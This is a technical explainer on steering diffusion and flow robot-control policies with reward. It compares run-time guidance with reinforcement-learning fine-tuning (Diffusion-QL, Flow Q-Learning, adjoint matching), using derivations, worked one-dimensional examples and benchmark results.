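# Reinforcement-learning fine-tuning of diffusion policies: training the objective into the weights

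## Diffusion policies and how a separate reward function can steer them

A diffusion policy is a controller that produces actions by removing noise. It starts with random numbers, which a neural network refines in a series of small steps into a movement that suits the situation, usually the movement of a robot arm or a simulated body. The method comes from image generation, where *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020) gave it the form that is now standard. From 2022 onward, researchers in robotics and reinforcement learning applied it to control, largely because it copies demonstrations well even when the demonstrators solved the same problem in different ways.

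A diffusion policy that imitates its demonstrators well also copies their faults, and the person running the robot may want something the demonstrators never tried to do. Reinforcement learning adds a reward, from which it estimates how much reward each action will bring. In guidance, an engineer keeps that estimate outside the policy, as a separate function that adjusts every denoising step while the robot acts. In reinforcement-learning fine-tuning, the engineer trains the policy further so that its weights reflect the estimate, and the robot then runs without the separate function. Under a common formulation, both methods aim at exactly the same distribution of actions, but someone who later wants to know or change what the system optimizes has a separate function to work with after guidance, and only the policy's weights in a robot that runs the fine-tuned policy.

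### States, actions and value

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes a state s (such as joint angles and camera images), takes an action a, receives a reward r(s,a) and moves to a new state. A policy π(a|s) assigns a probability to each action in each state. Training aims to maximize the total reward, with later rewards reduced by a discount factor γ, usually a little below one.

Three quantities built on that total recur often. Q(s,a) is the expected discounted reward after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. V(s) is the average of Q over the actions the policy would take in s. The advantage, A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s), measures how much better an action is than the policy's usual behavior in that state. Q isn't known exactly in realistic tasks, so a second network, the critic, estimates it from experience, and everything that follows depends on how accurate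 that estimate is.

In online reinforcement learning, the policy collects new data by acting and learns from it. In offline reinforcement learning, it learns only from a fixed dataset collected earlier by people or another policy. *Diffusion Policies as an Expressive Policy Class for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hunt and Zhou, 2022) describes a standard problem with offline learning. The critic's value estimates, called Q-values, are unreliable for actions that aren't in the dataset, and a policy trained to maximize them drifts toward actions the critic has overestimated. Online training can partly correct these errors because the robot can try the actions and observe the results. Offline training can't, which is why many offline methods keep the new policy close to the data.

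### Generating an action by denoising

Training a diffusion policy starts with ruining good actions. Take an action a from the dataset, pick a noise level k, and mix in Gaussian noise ε:

x = αa + σε, with α² + σ² = 1

Both α and σ depend on the noise level k. As α decreases from near 1 to near 0, the mixture x changes from almost the original action to almost pure noise. A network ε̂(x, s, k) learns to predict the noise ε from the noisy action x, the state s and the noise level k by minimizing the squared error ‖ε − ε̂(x, s, k)‖².

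That loss contains no reward. Training on it is imitation, often called behavior cloning, and Wang and colleagues note that this alone will not produce a policy that outperforms whatever generated the data. The policy before any reinforcement learning is called the base policy.

To act, the system draws pure noise and runs the process backwards. Each step draws a slightly cleaner action from a Gaussian distribution:

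next x ~ N(μ, v), where μ = c · (x − d · ε̂(x, s, k))

The noise schedule, a list of constants chosen in advance, sets c, d and the variance v for each level, so in the usual setup the network controls only the mean. The steps from pure noise to finished action form the denoising chain. Each step is a Gaussian with a known mean and variance, but the distribution of finished actions can have several peaks, which robots need. In *Diffusion Policy*, Chi, Xu and colleagues (2023) give the example of an arm that must push a T-shaped block and can go around it on the left or the right. Their policy learned both routes and committed to one in each run. A policy that outputs a single Gaussian tends to put its probability in the middle, where, as Wang and colleagues point out, the demonstrations have almost none.

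The noise-guessing network also learns, in effect, the score of the noisy actions at each noise level. The score of a distribution is the gradient of its log density, ∇ log p(x), and it points in the direction in which the density increases fastest. The best possible guess of the noise equals −σ times this score, so the sampler can use the network's guesses to move toward more probable actions, adding some random noise along the way. Ho, Jain and Abbeel compared their sampler to Langevin dynamics, a procedure from physics that works the same way.

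Steering means sampling from the base distribution multiplied by some preference. Because the logarithm of a product is a sum, the new slope is the old slope plus the slope of the preference's logarithm. The policy's network does not need to change.

Flow policies are closely related to diffusion policies, but the network learns a velocity field instead of a noise estimate. For each partly formed action it outputs a direction and speed, and the sampler follows that velocity from the initial noise to the action. The initial noise is the only source of randomness. In the simplest version, training draws a straight line between a noise sample and a dataset action and teaches the network the line's direction. Diffusion models can also be sampled without fresh noise between steps. *Contrastive Energy Prediction for Exact Energy-Guided Diffusion Sampling in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Lu,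 Chen and colleagues, 2023) writes the denoising process as an ordinary differential equation driven by the same score. Most of what holds for diffusion policies therefore also holds for flow policies, except for methods that need each step to be random.

### Whole plans and action chunks

"Diffusion for control" covers two designs that differ in what the network generates.

*Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis* (Janner, Du and colleagues, 2022) introduced Diffuser, which generates an entire trajectory at once. Its output is an array with one column per time step, each holding a state and an action, so the plan includes both what the robot should do and what is predicted to happen. The robot executes the first action, discards the rest, observes its new state and plans again. *Bayesian Flow Networks for Offline Trajectory Planning* (2026) describes diffusion models of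 this kind as the basis of the state of the art in its field.

Chi and colleagues dropped the future states. Their network takes the last few observations as input and generates an action chunk, a short run of consecutive actions. The robot carries out part of the chunk before the network generates the next one. Because the network doesn't predict future camera images, it runs faster and its actions are more accurate. Across 15 manipulation tasks, all trained by imitation, this design beat earlier methods by 46.9% on average. Wang and colleagues use the same idea with a chunk of one action. *Diffusion Models for Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Xu, Guo and colleagues (2025), classifies designs that generate future states as trajectory optimization and those that generate only actions as policy learning.

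A full plan includes the states its actions are predicted to lead to, so a reward function can add up the reward along the plan, and a person can inspect those states. An action chunk contains no predicted states, so a critic has to estimate how much reward the actions will lead to.

Speed constrains both designs. *STEP* (2026), a paper on faster robot policies, reports that high-quality actions usually require nearly 100 denoising steps. Chi and colleagues trained with 100 steps but used 10 at run time, which took about 0.1 seconds on a consumer graphics card. Guidance adds a gradient computation to each step, and this extra computation is one practical reason for training the objective into the weights.

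### Guidance

The technique began with pictures. Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, trained a classifier to recognize the subject of an image even through heavy noise, then used it to push an image generator toward a chosen subject. The algebra is short. One denoising step draws from a Gaussian with mean μ and variance v. Multiply that Gaussian by the classifier's probability for the wanted label. Over the small distance of one step the logarithm of that probability is nearly a straight line with some slope g, and a Gaussian times the exponential of a straight line is again a Gaussian, with the same variance and its mean moved by v·g. So the guided step is

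next x ~ N(μ + w·v·g, v)

where w, the guidance weight, sets how hard to push.

The derivation gives a guidance weight of 1, but in practice this was too weak for an image model trained without class labels. The classifier gave the generated images about a 50% chance of belonging to the intended class, but they didn't look like that class. At weight 10, the classifier's confidence rose to nearly 100% and the images looked right. For a model already trained on class labels, going from no guidance to weight 10 raised precision (roughly, the share of generated images that look real) from 0.69 to 0.88, but cut recall (how much of the variety in real images the model covers) from 0.63 to 0.32.

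Diffuser does the same with reward in place of a label. Janner and colleagues first train the trajectory model on all available data, without reward. They then train a separate network to predict the total reward of a noisy trajectory. During planning, they move the mean of each denoising step along that network's gradient. Two rewards can be combined by adding their gradients.

A separate reward function is most useful when the task changes. Janner and colleagues trained one Diffuser on 10,000 demonstrations of block stacking and used it for three tasks, changing only the guiding function. On a scale where 100 is a perfect stack, it scored 58.7 at building a tower without any guide, 45.6 at stacking in a prescribed order and 58.9 at rearranging blocks to match a reference. BCQ and CQL, two offline reinforcement-learning algorithms trained for the same tasks, both scored zero on the last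 two. Some of that gap surely comes from the diffusion model itself, since BCQ and CQL used older architectures, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of keeping the objective separate instead of training it in. With a single fixed reward, the advantage disappeared on a standard set of simulated running tasks, where Diffuser averaged 77.5 and CQL 77.6.

Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, found a way to guide without a second network. They train one model on labeled data and randomly blank out the label part of the time, so that the same network learns both the distribution for each label c and the overall distribution. At run time the sampler exaggerates the difference between them:

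guided estimate = (1 + w) · ε̂(x, c) − w · ε̂(x)

With w = 0 this is the plain conditional model. Larger values of w push samples away from what is typical in general and toward what is distinctive of c. Classifier-free guidance was developed partly because following a classifier's gradient to raise its output resembles an adversarial attack, in which small changes to an input fool the classifier without making the input more like the real thing. A critic is also a neural network, so following its gradient carries the same risk.

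Classifier-free guidance needs a label to condition on, but a reward is a number. An engineer with a critic can turn its output into a label, for instance by marking each action in the data as having positive or negative advantage. Otherwise, guidance has to use the gradient of the reward function.

### The reward-tilted policy

What distribution should a reward-seeking policy aim for? "The actions with the highest Q" is a poor answer when Q is an estimate that fails away from the data. The usual compromise charges a price for departing from the base policy:

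maximize over π: E[Q(s,a)] − β · KL(π ‖ base)

The expectation is over actions drawn from π. KL(π ‖ base) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log π(a|s) − log base(a|s) over the same actions. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π favors actions the base policy rarely takes. The temperature β sets how strongly this divergence is penalized.

This problem has an exact solution. Define a candidate, the reward-tilted policy:

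π*(a|s) = base(a|s) · exp(Q(s,a)/β) / Z(s)

Here Z(s) is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one, namely the average of exp(Q/β) under the base policy. Now measure how far an arbitrary policy π is from π*. Substituting the definition into the divergence gives

KL(π ‖ π*) = KL(π ‖ base) − E[Q]/β + log Z(s)

and multiplying by β and rearranging gives

E[Q] − β · KL(π ‖ base) = β · log Z(s) − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

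The left side is the quantity to maximize. On the right, the first term does not depend on π, and the second is never positive and equals zero only at π = π*. The tilted policy π* is therefore the unique maximizer. It multiplies the base policy's probability for each action by a factor that grows exponentially with value, so an action with zero probability under the base policy keeps zero probability, whatever value the critic assigns it. Lu and colleagues start from the same formula, but their β is an inverse temperature, so a larger β in their paper steers the policy more strongly toward reward.

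A one-dimensional case makes all of this concrete. Let there be a single state, let the action be one number, and let the base policy be N(0,1), a bell curve around zero with variance one. Let Q(a) = 2a, so bigger is always better, and let β = 1. The tilted density is proportional to

exp(−a²/2) · exp(2a), which is proportional to exp(−(a − 2)²/2)

and that is N(2,1). The whole curve slides two units to the right and keeps its width. The KL cost is 2²/2 = 2 nats (a nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms). Average Q rises from 0 to 4, the penalty takes 2 back, and the net gain is 2, which equals log Z as the derivation requires.

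For other temperatures, the policy's mean is 2/β and its KL divergence from the base policy is 2/β² nats. At β = 1/3, the policy centers on an action of 6, where the base policy's density is about 65 million times lower than at its peak. A dataset drawn from the base policy would contain essentially no actions like it, so a learned critic would have to extrapolate to estimate their value. With no penalty, the policy's mean grows without bound.

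### What exact guidance requires

The correct guidance term to add to the score differs from the critic's gradient at the current noisy action. In the example, that gradient is 2 everywhere, and the example is simple enough to compute the correct term.

Suppose the base policy's actions are noised as x = αa + σε, with α² + σ² = 1. The noisy actions still follow N(0,1), so their score is −x. The tilted policy's actions, noised the same way, follow N(2α, 1), with score −x + 2α. The exact guidance is the difference between the two scores, 2α. Near the end of denoising, α is close to 1 and the guidance nearly matches the critic's gradient of 2. At the start, α is close to 0 and so is the guidance, because almost pure noise carries almost no information about which action it will become. A constant push of 2 is therefore far too strong in the early steps. With a sampler that adds fresh noise at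 each of many small steps, the finished actions end up around 4 instead of 2.

Lu and colleagues worked out the general version. The exact guidance at any noise level is the gradient of

log E[exp(Q(a)/β)]

where the expectation runs over the clean actions a that could lie behind the current noisy one. Earlier methods used something easier. Diffuser's return network learns the average reward behind a noisy trajectory, and other methods evaluate the reward at the average clean sample. Lu and colleagues proved that neither yields samples from the tilted distribution in general. The running example is too kind to expose the error: for a straight-line Q both shortcuts give 2α, the right answer. Bend Q and they fail. With Q(a) = −a²/2 the exact term is −α²x/(2 − α²), while both shortcuts give −α²x, which is up to twice too strong at high noise.

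They train a third network, alongside the policy and the critic, to predict the exact quantity by comparing noisy actions with one another. On the simulated running tasks, this approach averaged 86.6, against 75.3 for Diffuser. Diffuser also plans whole trajectories, while their method generates single actions, so the difference can't be attributed to exactness alone. The guarantee of exactness assumes unlimited data and network capacity.

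In the example, multiplying the exact guidance term by a weight w gives N(2w, 1), the tilted policy for a temperature of 1/w. This match does not hold in general, because w multiplies the logarithm while the temperature is inside it. Increasing w takes little compute and moves behavior in roughly the intended direction, but the resulting policy usually no longer solves any simple optimization problem.

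### One target, two places to keep the objective

Fine-tuning can aim at the same tilted policy. In *Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models*, Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2024) define the goal of fine-tuning as maximizing average reward minus a KL penalty against the pre-trained model. The solution is the pre-trained distribution multiplied by exp(reward/temperature), the same form as above. They also count classifier guidance as a fine-tuning method, which they call "value-weighted sampling", alongside weighted training, in which the model imitates high-reward samples more heavily. In *Extracting Reward Functions from Diffusion Models*, Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2023) observe that a successful policy can come from training on expert trajectories or from steering a mediocre model with a reward function.

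A perfectly guided policy and a perfectly fine-tuned one can be impossible to tell apart by their actions. In the example, both draw actions from N(2,1). The guided system consists of an unchanged N(0,1) policy and a separate reward function, 2a, that someone can read, plot, scale or delete. The fine-tuned system is a network whose score is −x + 2α, with no part labeled as the reward.

Suppose the objective flips to −2a because the operator changed their mind or discovered a sign error. The guided system's extra term becomes −2α, so its next action comes from N(−2,1), which scores 4 on average under the new objective. The fine-tuned policy keeps drawing from N(2,1) until someone retrains it, and scores −4 on average, compared with 0 for the base policy.

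In practice, switching to a new reward is not always this easy. If the reward is a known formula with a usable gradient, as with the goals in the block-stacking tasks, it can be used directly. If it exists only as data, someone has to train a new critic, and the exact guidance method of Lu and colleagues also requires a new guidance network. The base policy stays the same in either case, and setting w = 0 immediately restores its behavior.

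## Training on a critic's gradient through the denoising steps

Guidance applies the critic's gradient to a partially denoised action while the robot is running. Training can instead use the same gradient to change the policy's weights. The policy generates an action, the critic scores it, and the chain rule gives the direction to move each weight to raise the score. Wang, Hunt and Zhou used this method, called Diffusion Q-learning or Diffusion-QL, in the paper that introduced diffusion policies to offline reinforcement learning. Much of the later work builds on it or compares against it.

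### The loss in Diffusion-QL

Training minimizes a sum of two terms:

L = L_d − α · E[Q(s, a⁰)]

The first term, L_d, is the noise-prediction loss used for imitation. The second contains a⁰, a fully denoised action that the current policy generates for a state from the dataset. Because of the minus sign, a higher critic score lowers the loss. Diffusion-QL trains on both terms from the beginning, so it never produces a separate base policy.

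The weight α needs some care because tasks pay out on very different scales. A maze that pays one point at the exit has Q-values of at most about one, while a running task that pays at every step can have Q-values in the hundreds. Wang and colleagues therefore set

α = η / E[|Q(s,a)|]

and treat the denominator as a constant when they compute gradients. Multiplying every reward by 100 now leaves the loss unchanged, and the setting η alone controls the balance between imitation and value. They chose it by type of task, from 0.005 for a simulated kitchen to 4.5 for one of the large mazes.

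The critic learns from the reward it observes plus its own estimate of what follows:

target = r + γ · min(Q₁(s′,a′), Q₂(s′,a′))

Here s′ is the next state and a′ is an action the policy generates in that state. The method trains two critics and uses the smaller of their estimates to counteract overestimation. It computes the target with target networks, which are slowly updated copies of the critics and the policy, because a critic trained on its own latest output can amplify its errors.

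The remaining step is to get from the critic's score to the policy's weights. Random sampling seems to block the way, since nobody can differentiate a dice roll. The standard solution, reparameterization, draws all the random numbers in advance. Each denoising step then computes

next x = μ(x, s) + √v · ε

with ε already fixed, so the finished action is an ordinary function of the weights. Backpropagation starts with the critic's gradient at a⁰, carries it back through the last denoising step, then through the one before it, and so on to the first. All steps share the same weights, so their contributions add up. The critic only ever has to score finished actions, whereas guidance also needs a value for noisy ones.

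### Why five steps

The imitation term takes the same compute however long the chain is, because each training example uses one randomly chosen noise level. The value term takes more compute as the chain grows, because every action it scores requires a complete pass through the chain and back, and the critic's target requires generating another action. Wang and colleagues tried chains of 2, 5, 10 and 20 steps on a few running tasks. Policies with longer chains learned faster and more steadily, but 5 steps was good enough, so they used that, far fewer than the 100 that Chi and colleagues used to train their robot policies. Wang and colleagues estimated that even a five-step policy takes four to five times as long to choose an action as a policy that needs a single network pass.

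### Four clusters of actions

To show why a diffusion policy helps, Wang and colleagues built a small test problem with one state. Each action is a point with two coordinates between −1 and 1. The dataset contains 10,000 actions in four tight clusters, centered 0.8 above, below, left and right of the origin.

The first test was imitation. A single Gaussian peaked in the empty space between the four clusters in the data. A conditional variational autoencoder, an older kind of generative network, found the clusters but also filled the space between them. A 50-step diffusion policy reproduced all four clusters.

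The second experiment added noisy rewards whose average depended on the cluster and was highest for the bottom one. Three earlier methods that keep a new policy close to the data failed. TD3+BC, which adds an imitation penalty to a simple policy, did not converge on the best cluster. BCQ put most of its actions in the four corners of the square, where there was no data, and BEAR scattered its actions. Diffusion-QL converged on the bottom cluster. An additional comparison used a mixture of several Gaussians, which can represent separate clusters. It imitated well with a suitable number of components but kept some probability on clusters with lower average rewards.

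The test suits diffusion policies because the clusters are cleanly separated and the best one is well represented in the data. It also has no sequence of decisions, so the critic's errors can't build up from one state to the next. Still, it shows that a poor model of the data can ruin reinforcement learning even when the rewards are easy to learn.

### Results on D4RL, and what overtook them

D4RL is a collection of fixed datasets for simulated control tasks, with scores scaled so that 100 is roughly expert performance. Diffusion-QL had the best score on 17 of the 20 tasks in the comparison.

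| Task group | Tasks won | Diffusion-QL average | Best other average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running | 7 of 9 | 88.0 | 77.6 (CQL) |
| Ant robot in a maze | 5 of 6 | 69.6 | 63.0 (IQL) |
| Robot hand with a pen | 2 of 2 | 65.1 | 56.5 (BCQ) |
| Kitchen | 3 of 3 | 69.0 | 53.3 (IQL) |

Wang and colleagues took the competitors' scores from earlier publications, so the methods weren't all tested under the same conditions. In a more informative controlled comparison on three of the running tasks, Diffusion-QL averaged 106.9. The same kind of training with the autoencoder in place of the diffusion model averaged 76.6, slightly worse than the 79.9 the autoencoder reached by imitation alone.

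These were strong results in 2022. *Flow Q-Learning* (Park, Li and Levine, 2025) later described D4RL as saturated and moved most of its testing to OGBench, a harder set of simulated navigation and manipulation tasks. *One-Step Flow Q-Learning* (Nguyen, 2025) reported that a policy that generates its action in a single step beat Diffusion-QL on D4RL by a large margin.

Park and colleagues also tested the principle behind Diffusion-QL on the new tasks with FBRAC, a flow policy trained by backpropagating the critic's gradient through its ten steps. The more expressive policy gained nothing overall when trained this way: averaged over the 50 OGBench tasks that don't use images, their published scores are about 29 for FBRAC and about 31 for ReBRAC, a well-tuned method with a simple Gaussian policy.

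### Derivatives that multiply

When training changes an early denoising step, every later step amplifies or shrinks the effect of that change, and the gradient contains the product of all those factors. If each step multiplies the effect by 1.5, the product is about 7.6 over 5 steps and about 4 × 10¹⁷ over 100. If each step multiplies it by 0.9, about 59% of the gradient remains after 5 steps and about 0.003% after 100, so the early steps get almost no training signal from the critic.

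In real policies the factor isn't constant, and the ability to represent several good actions itself produces large factors. For example, a flow policy might have one-dimensional actions and two equally likely routes, centered at −1 and +1, each with a standard deviation of 0.25. Paths in a one-dimensional flow can't cross, so negative starting noise goes left and positive noise goes right. The derivative of the finished action with respect to the noise then equals the density of the noise divided by the density of the resulting action. This derivative is about 0.4 in the middle of either route and about 745 at zero noise, where a tiny change decides between left and right. Roughly one draw in 140 has a derivative above 10. A training batch of 256 actions, the size Wang and colleagues used, would contain about two of these draws, and they could dominate the update.

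Several papers report that backpropagating through the denoising chain can be unstable. *Generative Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how a deep chain amplifies gradients from both the critic and the denoising network, and lists truncated backpropagation and very small learning rates as common remedies. *Test-Time Gradient Guidance of Flow Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a one-dimensional example in which the gradient through the chain becomes extremely unstable, although the paper uses that gradient to steer a fixed policy, not to train one. According to *Reversal Q-Learning* (2026), backpropagation through the chain sometimes works well, but the risk of instability grows with the number of steps.

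Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *VINE*, dispute the usual diagnosis and blame the standard way of sampling from a flow policy, which draws noise once and then follows a single path. Their sampler makes a rough estimate of the finished action, then repeatedly mixes in fresh noise, less each time, and has the network estimate the action again. Over ten steps, the weight on the previous estimate rises from 0 to 0.9. This weight also multiplies the derivative at each step, which probably explains part of the improvement. In their experiments, the standard sampler produced frequent large spikes in the gradient, and theirs did not. Their method averaged 60 over 40 OGBench tasks, against 12 for FBRAC.

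Two results limit what we can conclude from this. The new sampler scored only 4 on a task group that involves moving two cubes, where Flow Q-Learning scored 46. The paper's imitation penalty may contribute to the low score, because it is the squared distance between a generated action and a dataset action, which on its own favors a policy that always outputs the average of the data. FBRAC's scores also vary a lot between papers. On the large ant maze, it scored 60 in the experiments by Park and colleagues and 2 in those by Yang and colleagues, who used a different evaluation protocol. The evidence supports the claim in the conclusion of *VINE* that the instability comes partly from the sampler, but not the stronger claim in its abstract that iterative generation doesn't cause the instability.

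### Actions the critic overrates

A stable gradient can still lead the policy to bad actions. Suppose ten actions are all worth exactly 0 and the critic's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the ten estimates will be about 1.5 on average. Choosing the action with the highest estimate therefore favors actions the critic overestimates, and a policy that follows the critic's gradient does the same over a continuous range of actions. The overestimate then enters the critic's next target, because that target uses an action chosen by the same policy. Taking the smaller of two critics' estimates reduces the bias, but it helps less when both critics make the same mistakes, which is likely because they learn from the same data.

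Diffusion-QL relies on the imitation term to keep the policy near actions the critic was trained on. That term is looser than the KL penalty behind the reward-tilted policy. The denoising loss comes from a bound on the likelihood of the data, so minimizing it roughly minimizes KL(data ‖ π), which has the two distributions in the opposite order from the tilted policy's penalty. KL(data ‖ π) mainly penalizes a policy for missing actions in the data, whereas the tilted policy's penalty rules out actions the base policy never takes. A policy that reproduces the data perfectly 90% of the time and takes an unseen action the other 10% incurs a penalty of only about 0.11 nats, however strange that action is. If the critic's estimate for the unseen action is high enough, taking it lowers the total loss.

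Diffusion-QL's settings reflect this danger. Wang and colleagues used a small η for the robot hand, because human demonstrations cover a narrow range of movements there, and a larger one for the mazes, where imitation alone fails. They took a rising imitation loss as a sign that the policy was leaving the data, so they stopped training and went back to the saved version with the second- or third-lowest loss. When they instead chose versions by testing them in the simulator, the average maze score rose from 69.6 to 75.4, and the score on one maze rose from 66.2 to 84.0. That test isn't possible in a purely offline setting.

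### Flow Q-Learning: a one-step policy tied to an imitator

Flow Q-Learning leaves the multi-step policy out of reward training altogether. Park and colleagues train three networks side by side:

1. A flow policy F(s,z) learns only to imitate the dataset. It turns noise z into an action in ten steps.
2. A critic learns Q in the usual way, from rewards and estimates of future value.
3. A one-step policy G(s,z) turns the same noise into an action with a single network pass.

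The third network minimizes

−Q(s, G(s,z)) + c · ‖G(s,z) − F(s,z)‖²

The first term raises the critic's score. The second is a distillation loss, which trains G to copy another network's output, in this case the action the imitator would have produced from the same noise. A larger c means more caution, whereas a larger α in Diffusion-QL means less. Park and colleagues also write α for this weight, which can cause confusion. The flow policy runs forward to supply a target, but no gradient passes back through its ten steps. Once training ends, only G runs on the robot.

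This removes the long product of derivatives. In the same 50-task comparison, Flow Q-Learning averaged about 44 and FBRAC about 29, with the same codebase and architecture and separate tuning for each method. On five tasks with image input, Flow Q-Learning scored 65 and FBRAC 22, but on D4RL's robot-hand tasks the gap was small, at 52 to 50. ReBRAC, which uses a simple policy, still beat Flow Q-Learning on the giant ant maze, 26 to 9. Flow Q-Learning also trains faster than FBRAC, and *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the deployed Flow Q-Learning policy avoids multi-step generation completely.

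The critic's errors remain. Park and colleagues tuned c separately for each environment, searching values from 3 to 1,000 on most tasks and up to 30,000 for the robot hand. They usually averaged the two critics' estimates because this often worked better than taking the smaller one, but they took the smaller one for the robot hand and the ant mazes.

The tie between G and F also differs from KL in that it limits how far actions move, without requiring that anyone ever took them. Park and colleagues show that the distillation loss is an upper bound on the squared Wasserstein distance, the smallest average squared distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose the imitator's actions are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the critic is Q(a) = 2a, and c = 1/2. The best one-step policy adds 2 to every action, giving actions between 1 and 3, none of which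 the imitator would produce. The reward-tilted policy would stay between −1 and 1 and choose the higher values more often.

The same tie can hold the policy back when there are two good routes. Suppose the imitator goes left (−1) half the time and right (+1) half the time, and the critic values left at 0 and right at 1. Moving a left-going sample to the right adds a penalty of 4c and raises the value by 1, so for c above 1/4 the best policy keeps going left about half the time. A tilted policy with β = 0.5 would go right 88% of the time, because it changes how often each route occurs instead of moving individual samples. If the value is flat around the left route, the critic's gradient may not even point toward the right one.

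*Learning Multimodal One-step Flow Policy via Value-weighted Optimal Transport* (2026) addresses this by replacing the fixed pairing. For each state, it draws a set of actions from each policy and matches the two sets, giving high-value actions more weight. The matching adds computation to training. According to the paper, the benefit should be greatest when the imitator offers several useful actions, and smaller when one target is enough.

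A one-step network also has to reproduce in a single pass what the flow builds up gradually, including the sudden switch between routes. Park and colleagues say their policy keeps most of the flow's expressiveness. *One-Step Generative Policies with Q-Learning* (2025) and Li and Levine's *Q-learning with Adjoint Matching* (2026) both describe lost expressiveness as a drawback of distillation. Pure imitation learning provides some evidence of how large the loss is. In *From Flow to One Step* (2026), a one-step student succeeded on 68.6% of simulated robot trials, against 74.1% for its 50-step teacher. That student learned to match sets of actions, so the figure doesn't transfer directly to Flow Q-Learning, which uses a paired training loss. Simply cutting a diffusion policy from 50 steps to one reduced its success rate from 18.7% to 1.8%.

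Diffusion-QL trains one network on both imitation and the critic's gradient, whereas Flow Q-Learning trains a one-step policy with the critic's gradient and a separate imitator without it. A developer who saves the imitator can later give both networks the same noise and measure how far reinforcement learning moved each action. This comparison covers only behavior, and the trained one-step policy still has no setting for adjusting the critic's influence.

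Li and Levine keep the multi-step policy and use adjoint matching to give each denoising step its own training target. They compute these targets with the derivatives of the original imitation policy, which stays unchanged. In a 40-task comparison by Yang and colleagues, their method averaged 55, compared with 44 for Flow Q-Learning.

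## Turning the critic into a target for each denoising step

The critic scores finished actions, but a flow policy runs its network at every denoising step. Diffusion-QL backpropagates the critic's gradient through the whole chain of steps, while Flow Q-Learning avoids this by training a one-step policy. In January 2026, Li and Levine published another method, Q-learning with Adjoint Matching (QAM). It uses the critic's gradient at the finished action to calculate a target for each earlier step, then trains each step separately with a squared loss. The calculation comes from generative modeling, where Domingo-Enrich and colleagues introduced adjoint matching in 2025.

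### Steering as a control problem

QAM uses two flow networks. The base network v_base(x,t) learns only to imitate the dataset, and the policy network v(x,t) learns from the critic. Both output a velocity for a partly formed action x at flow time t, which runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (finished action). Both also take the state as input, which the formulas below leave out. The policy network should minimize

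E[ ∫ (2/σ²) · ‖v(x,t) − v_base(x,t)‖² dt − Q(s,a)/β ]

The integral penalizes every departure from the base velocity between t = 0 and t = 1, and the last term rewards the value of the finished action. This is an optimal control problem whose goal is to reach a good end state with as little steering as possible.

The paths come from a noisy version of the flow:

dx = (2v(x,t) − x/t) dt + σ dB, with σ² = 2(1−t)/t

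Here dB stands for small, fresh Gaussian shocks. With many noise schedules, a sampler can add this noise to a flow without changing the distribution of partly formed actions, as long as the rest of the equation compensates. QAM uses a "memoryless" schedule, in which the noise near t = 0 is so strong that the finished action is independent of the noise it started from.

The best steered process multiplies the base probability of each path by exp(Q(s,a)/β)/Z(x₀), where a is the action the path ends at and Z(x₀) is the average of exp(Q/β) over base paths that start at x₀. With the memoryless schedule, the final action is independent of x₀, so Z is the same for every starting point and finished actions exactly follow the reward-tilted policy, base(a|s) · exp(Q(s,a)/β)/Z(s).

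With little fresh noise, this fails badly. In the running example, where the base policy is N(0,1) and Q(a) = 2a, the plain base flow maps every starting number to itself. The factor exp(Q(a)/β)/Z(x₀) is then always 1, so the optimal policy stays at N(0,1) no matter how steeply Q rises with a.

### The lean adjoint

Backpropagating this objective along the path would bring back the instability of Diffusion-QL. The standard tool for such problems is the adjoint g(t), the gradient of the remaining cost with respect to the partly formed action at time t. It equals −∇Q(s,a)/β at t = 1, and an equation carries it backward from there. If u = v − v_base is the correction to the base velocity, every term in that equation that depends on derivatives of u combines into

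−(4/σ²) · ∇u · (u + σ²g/2)

At the optimum, the bracket averages to zero, because the best correction is the average of −σ²g/2. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues therefore dropped the whole expression. The remainder is the lean adjoint:

dg̃/dt = −∇(2v_base − x/t) · g̃, with g̃ = −∇Q(s,a)/β at t = 1

The policy network then minimizes the sum over steps of

‖(2/σ)(v − v_base) + σg̃‖²

so its target at each step is v_base − σ²g̃/2. One round of training has four parts:

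1. Ten critics learn from stored transitions. In most tasks, their target is the average of their estimates minus half the standard deviation, which lowers it where they disagree.
2. The current policy generates an action in ten noisy steps.
3. The critic's gradient at that action goes backward through the base network, one step at a time, and gives a lean adjoint for each step.
4. The policy network fits the resulting targets, while the base network continues to learn by imitation.

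Ordinary backpropagation multiplies derivatives of the network being trained. An update that makes this network steeper also enlarges the next gradient, which can make the network steeper still. QAM avoids this loop because it samples paths from the policy network but leaves that network's derivatives with respect to the action out of the gradient. The base network's derivatives still multiply along the chain, and they can be large where the base policy separates two routes. But they don't grow in response to the critic, because the critic isn't used to train the base network.

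Dropping terms from the gradient doesn't change the solution here. Li and Levine adapt a proof that the loss has a single stationary point, at which the policy is exactly the reward-tilted policy for every state in the dataset. At that point, the average correction for a noisy action is σ²/2 times the exact guidance term of Lu and colleagues, so QAM trains into the weights the guidance that their method adds at run time. The proof treats the velocity field as freely adjustable and the critic as given. A real network can stop short of the stationary point, and a wrong critic tilts the policy toward the wrong actions.

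### The running example, step by step

In a flow, the partly formed action is x = (1−t)z + ta, where the noise z and the base action a are independent draws from N(0,1). Its variance is D = (1−t)² + t². The base velocity is the average of a − z given x. The covariance of a − z with x is t − (1−t) = 2t − 1, so

v_base = (2t−1)x/D

The lean adjoint therefore obeys

dg̃/dt = −(2(2t−1)/D − 1/t) · g̃

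with g̃ = −2 at t = 1, since Q has slope 2 and β = 1. Because 2(2t−1) is the derivative of D, the solution is g̃ = −2t/D. The correction to the base velocity is then

−σ²g̃/2 = ((1−t)/t) · (2t/D) = 2(1−t)/((1−t)² + t²)

The correction is 2 at t = 0, rises to about 2.4 near t = 0.3, and returns to 2 at t = 0.5. It then falls to about 0.24 at t = 0.9 and 0 at t = 1. Late corrections fade because the weight 2/σ² penalizes steering more heavily as the fresh noise shrinks.

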